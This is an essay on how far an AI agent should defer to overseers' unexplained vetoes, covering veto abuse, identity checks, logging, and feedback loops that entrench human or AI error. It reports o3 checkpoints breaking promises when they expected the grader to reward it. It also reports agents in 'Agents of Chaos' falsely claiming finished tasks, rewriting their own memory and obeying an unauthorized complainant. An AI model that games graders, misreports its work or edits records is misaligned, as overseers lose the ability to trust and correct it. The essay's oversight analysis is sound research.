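An agent that has learned to seek approval behaves just like one that wants to do good work, as long as good work earns approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader (the process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other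 copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did whatever it predicted the grader would favor. These versions never reached the public, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders reward in particular situations.

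An engineer who judges an AI agent's work by feel is easy to please. If she listed her criteria, a colleague could check the work against them. When her only test is whether a report feels right, the agent can learn to write reports that feel right. Her approval or silence is then weaker evidence that the work is sound. Her objections are still informative, because an agent trying to proceed gains nothing by making her uneasy, and they may be more informative when the report is polished.

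### How people can abuse a veto

The risk of abuse is another reason to accept unexplained vetoes more readily than unexplained permissions. A forged veto usually causes only a delay, though an agent that accepts vetoes from anyone is easy to obstruct. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* supports a similar asymmetry in training, arguing that prohibitions are a sounder signal than preferences.

*Agents of Chaos* describes an AI agent that had published researchers' names without their consent. One of those researchers, who had no authority over the agent, complained and rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. The agent deleted names from its memory, showed him internal files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. This lasted until the agent's owner told it that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave. The complaint may have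 worked so well because it was justified, but the agent mistook it for authority to give orders.

Insiders can use selective vetoes to get the outcome they want. A manager who vetoes every supplier except his brother's has chosen the supplier without approving one. An engineer might block only a rival team's plans, and each veto would look like reasonable caution. Even a pattern of vetoes could be innocent, since the rival team may write worse plans. Running the blocked plans on a copy of the system would help show whether they deserved to be blocked.

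Some vetoes act as permissions because they remove a protection, as "don't send that alert" and "don't make a backup" do. An agent should therefore judge an instruction by its effects, and ask for more justification when a "don't" makes harm more likely or leaves only one option.

### Safeguards and their costs

**Confirming identity.** The agent could check overseers against a list of fixed account numbers, which would have exposed the impostor in the new conversation. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues point out that this is harder for agents that work across several platforms. The agent should also carry its suspicions from one conversation to the next. But identity checks take time, and someone who sees records disappearing may not be able to log in right away. The agent could pause briefly at almost anyone's request but require a confirmed overseer to extend or lift the pause. Strangers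 could then interrupt it repeatedly with false alarms, so the company would have to limit how often they can trigger a pause.

Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the passage supported the change. This cut harmful changes from 171 to 76 across three models, but it helped less when the other side gave an argument. An agent that applied the rule strictly would also ignore every hunch, because a hunch comes with nothing to check. The rule suits strangers' claims and requests for permission better than a confirmed overseer's veto.

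An impostor or a dishonest insider will find it harder to get a permission approved if a second person has to agree. The two reviewers should judge separately, because otherwise whoever misled the first can use that reviewer's confidence to persuade the second. It also helps if insiders can't predict who will review their requests, or when. The company shouldn't require two people for a veto, since a colleague may lack the experience behind an engineer's hunch.

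An AI reviewer would be cheaper but may be too easily swayed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had AI models choose between two answers, then put mild social pressure on them to switch. Across thirteen models, the median model switched 91% of the time.

A log of every judgment can reveal selective blocking and show what the overseer knew when she decided. The agent must not be able to edit this log. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instructions and memory, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

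Overseers may not notice if somebody changes the record of their decisions. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, then sometimes showed them the other answer as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the swaps, and many explained why the answer they had rejected was better. Asking the engineer on Monday to confirm what she approved on Saturday is therefore a weak check. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, but the engineer can do this only for the part of her judgment that she can put into words. Logging may also lead an engineer to stop raising alarms if she expects to answer for every false one.

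**Limits on irreversible acts.** The company could configure the storage system so that nobody, including the agent, can erase the old machines for thirty days. This works against every kind of abuse described here because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the time. A day's wait probably wouldn't undo the effect of a persuasive report, but it would give someone else time to read the logs. The company would have to pay for the extra storage, and it would sometimes need to delete data at once, such as leaked passwords. Someone must therefore be able to lift the limit, and anyone who wanted the machines wiped would then try to deceive that person.

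## How deference can make human error permanent

An overseer can unintentionally mislead an agent. Suppose the agent installs some updates while customers are using the servers, and the engineer once saw one of these live updates destroy an afternoon's orders. The company fixed the fault, but she has distrusted live updates ever since. Each month the agent proposes 20 live updates, all harmless, and she vetoes 18 because they feel wrong.

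Her mistake can become permanent in five steps:

1. The agent obeys her, so the 18 updates don't run.
2. Nobody finds out that they would have been harmless.
3. The company trains the agent on her decisions so that it will propose better plans.
4. The agent learns to rate live updates as dangerous and stops proposing them.
5. A new manager asks the agent whether live updates are safe. It says no, and everyone takes this as confirmation that she was right.

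The first two steps create the same problem faced by bail researchers, who cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a machine learning system that does not account for this problem can enter a loop that only reinforces its past misjudgements, and that the usual approach of acting on the current best estimate often performs poorly.

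### How long a mistaken veto can last

Suppose the company will accept live updates once it is 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them do harm. It would need about 60 harmless updates in a row, because if 5% did harm, the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. At two updates a month, that takes 30 months. If the company also ran a random quarter of the vetoed updates, limited to ones it could reverse, an average of 6.5 updates would run each month, and it would reach 60 in about nine months.

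| Share of vetoed updates that run anyway | Updates run per month | Months until 60 have run | Months until 60 vetoed ones have run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 | Never |
| A tenth | 3.8 | 16 | 33 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 9 | 13 |
| Half | 11 | 5 | 7 |

The last column matters because the engineer chose which two updates to allow. If she picked the smallest ones, 60 successes among them would be weak evidence about the rest.

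*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) gives a more general reason for random releases. A decision-maker can learn the best policy from its own records as long as every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. Deciding every case by coin toss would also work, but people would not accept a court releasing defendants that way.

Random releases do harm if the engineer is right, though the company would soon find out. If 30% of live updates did harm, the chance of at least one failure in the first 13 random releases would be 99%, and those releases would take two months. The customers affected by that failure would not have agreed to take part in a test. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) notes that people may find it repugnant to harm someone today for the possible benefit of others later. It adds that a failure to explore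 has also been blamed for unfair predictive policing. The company can avoid much of this conflict by testing on copies of its systems first. It should also choose the releases by a lottery that the agent doesn't control, because otherwise the agent would be deciding which vetoes to obey.

### How training can enlarge the mistake

The third and fourth steps can turn a strong tendency into an absolute rule. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified 65% of the sets as more sad.

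The researchers then trained the model on other labels with the same 53% lean.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | How often the model answered "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 65% |
| Random answers | 50% | 100% |

A model that can't predict individual labels can still gain accuracy by favouring the more common one. When the labels were random, answering "more sad" every time matched 53% of them, and no other strategy would have done better.

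Unexplained vetoes are likely to be noisy labels, since people are inconsistent and the agent may lack the cues they respond to. If the agent can't tell which 18 of the 20 updates the engineer will veto, its best guess for each one is a veto. It then stops proposing the two she would have allowed, which extends the 30 months indefinitely. An agent trained to estimate a 90% chance of a veto for each update would describe her more accurately, but it would still drop all 20 if it avoids any plan with a high chance of a veto.

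Glickman and Sharot also found that the enlarged bias can pass back to people. A new group gave their own answers before seeing the model's answer to each set. They began without an overall bias, but by the last block of trials they were answering "more sad" 61% of the time. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear change. The model had less effect when the researchers described it as a person, so part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. In a second experiment, where people judged the movement of dots, they underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

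These were quick judgments with little at stake, and the researchers don't know how long the effect lasts. An accurate algorithm also improved people's judgments of the dots. The engineer could therefore learn from an agent trained on real outcomes, but an agent trained on her vetoes would repeat her mistake and reinforce it.

### Why the agent's agreement is weak evidence

The engineer's only evidence against live updates is one bad afternoon. If the agent learns her opinion and she then treats its opinion as independent, she counts that afternoon twice. The agent can then learn her stronger opinion, and the cycle can repeat. If each gives the other's opinion full weight, her confidence grows by another afternoon's worth of evidence with every exchange. If each discounts the other's opinion by half, her confidence levels off at one and a third afternoons' worth.

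Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this kind of double-counting in a group of one AI and N − 1 people. The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where

- *λ₁* is the weight the AI gives each person's belief.
- *λ₂* is the weight each person gives the AI's belief.

A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. With one engineer, the condition holds only if at least one of the two, the engineer or the AI, trusts the other more than itself. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, although people may give the AI less weight than that. An agent that serves a whole company could therefore entrench a belief that would have faded between two colleagues.

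In this model, everyone keeps making new observations, and below the threshold those observations eventually lead the group to the truth. A company that has stopped running live updates gets no new observations, so it can stay wrong even if nobody trusts the agent much.

In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, 100 AI agents consulted an "authority" that had only merged their own opinions, and on all four topics the group ended up near one extreme. The evidence from real use is weaker than the theory. In more than 800,000 ChatGPT conversations that the researchers studied, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to start narrowing when a new version of a model arrived. But over the whole period, the range narrowed in messages to GPT-4 and widened in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the declines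 that followed new versions.

Asking someone to look into the question may not break the loop. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. They became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A manager who hears from the agent that live updates are dangerous and then searches for evidence will probably find plenty of stories about failed updates.

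Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and were right just as often, about 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but a group of ten is too small to show that those answers kept people from doing better. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some people read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the AI. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

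### Losing the practice that intuition needs

A company's engineers may be less able to notice the mistake if the agent has taken over much of their work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. Their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but used it only on some days. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

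*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. It points out that the study wasn't randomised, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but their adjusted detection rate afterwards was about the same as before. The trial can't exclude a small loss of skill, and it counted polyps rather than adenomas, but it makes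 a large and general loss less likely.

In both studies, the doctors kept examining patients themselves. An engineer may lose much more practice. Suppose she used to carry out 200 updates a year and the agent now handles the 180 routine ones. A newcomer would need ten years to see as many updates as she once saw in one year. The newcomer would also see only the unusual ones, and it is hard to sense that something is abnormal without having seen routine updates.

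This removes long practice with quick feedback, one of the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition. The agent could keep giving the newcomer's objections the weight that the older engineer's had earned. To prevent this, the company could have engineers carry out some routine updates themselves and predict the results of other updates before seeing them. That would use some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

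### Oversight in name only

Having a person in charge can discourage people from looking for mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that they rely on people to catch errors that people mostly can't catch. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use and shift the blame for failures from those who chose the algorithm to those who operate it.

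One of Green's examples is a man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the police should not have been using the system at all, even with better investigators.

A company that tells customers "an engineer reviews every update" may reassure them in the same way, even if nobody has checked whether her vetoes do any good. The statement shields the agent's mistakes from scrutiny as well as hers. Green proposes that government agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm. A company could at least publish how often its overseers' vetoes are right.

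Green acknowledges contrary evidence, including a study in which staff using a family screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. His criticism also applies mainly to oversight used as quality control. A working off switch can be worth having even if the person who controls it judges updates poorly, but the company shouldn't present the switch as proof that the updates are good.

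### When the AI is the one that is wrong

An agent that dismisses human hunches can entrench its own errors through the same loop. *Sayer* (2021) gives an example from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where a system decides how long to wait for machines that have stopped responding. If it never waits more than three minutes, its records can't show what would have happened after four. More records of the same kind make the estimates more precise but don't remove the bias. People may try a longer wait only because an engineer feels the current one is too short.

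An agent can also collect evidence of progress while it gets worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses an AI system that repeatedly tests several changes to itself and adopts the one with the best score, provided it beats the current version. If every change makes the system slightly worse but the test is noisy, some changes will look like improvements by luck, and the system adopts only from those. If each change lowers true performance by 0.2 points and the system adopts one in half of its rounds, it will lose 10 points in 100 rounds while recording about 50 improvements. Testing more candidates increases the loss, and using larger tests reduces it.

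An engineer who says that the agent "isn't as good as it was" would then be right, despite 50 measurements to the contrary. The company could check by comparing the current version with the original on new tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

A mistaken veto leaves no evidence that it was mistaken, while the damage is often visible when the agent wrongly ignores a hunch and goes ahead. This is a real drawback of readily accepting unexplained vetoes, even if each one does little harm. But some damage, such as a security hole, can stay hidden, so letting the agent proceed would not reliably expose its mistakes either.

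### Keeping mistakes open to correction

A veto on one update need not expire, but an unexplained veto on all live updates could lapse after, say, three months unless someone renews it. The engineer might renew it out of habit, so renewal should require new evidence, such as results from trial runs on a copy of the system. When a veto on an irreversible action lapses, the agent should have to ask again rather than treat the action as approved. Expiry has no effect if the agent has already learned not to propose live updates.

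Someone could go through the vetoed updates with the engineer later, when there is less pressure, to look for her reasons, as researchers did with the nurses who sensed infections in newborns. She might remember the lost orders, and a colleague could tell her about the repair. But she may invent a plausible reason, or whoever is helping her may look only for evidence that she was right, so they should look for reasons for and against her vetoes and turn any explanation into a prediction. If she decides that updates to the billing system are the dangerous ones, the company can test some on a copy of it. A reason that passes this test becomes a rule that others can apply after she leaves.

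**Keeping unscored judgments out of training.** The agent can obey a veto without learning that the vetoed action was harmful. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a related design, which their company has built. Human corrections first go into a memory that guides the agent's work and that people can reverse. They enter training only once there are enough of them and they show a statistically significant pattern. Each change to the model can be traced to the human decisions behind it.

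That threshold would not stop the engineer's mistake, because 18 vetoes a month soon form a very clear pattern. Instead, the company should wait for outcomes, and until then record only that she objected. Weber and Taneja's design also gives an agent more freedom when people correct it less often. They warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting occasional test cases. In the engineer's case, a low rate could also mean that the agent has learned to avoid whatever she dislikes.

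Personal taste and team standards are exceptions, because the agent can learn them from the people who set them. A moral objection may never have an outcome to score it against. The agent could obey such an objection without learning from it what is right.

If the engineer blocks someone's update, that person should be able to appeal to someone else. The reviewer should judge the update before hearing the engineer's view or the agent's, because the agent may have learned its view from the engineer. Green notes that the right to ask for human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, that many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it, and that correcting a decision can take a long time.

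The agent could also request a review by reporting that it has obeyed the same unexplained veto for six months and has no results that show whether the veto is right. It would keep obeying the engineer in the meantime, so the request would not undermine her authority. But if the agent drops an update without proposing it, there is no veto to review. To catch those cases, the company would need a record of the plans the agent considered and dropped, and someone would have to try a few of them.
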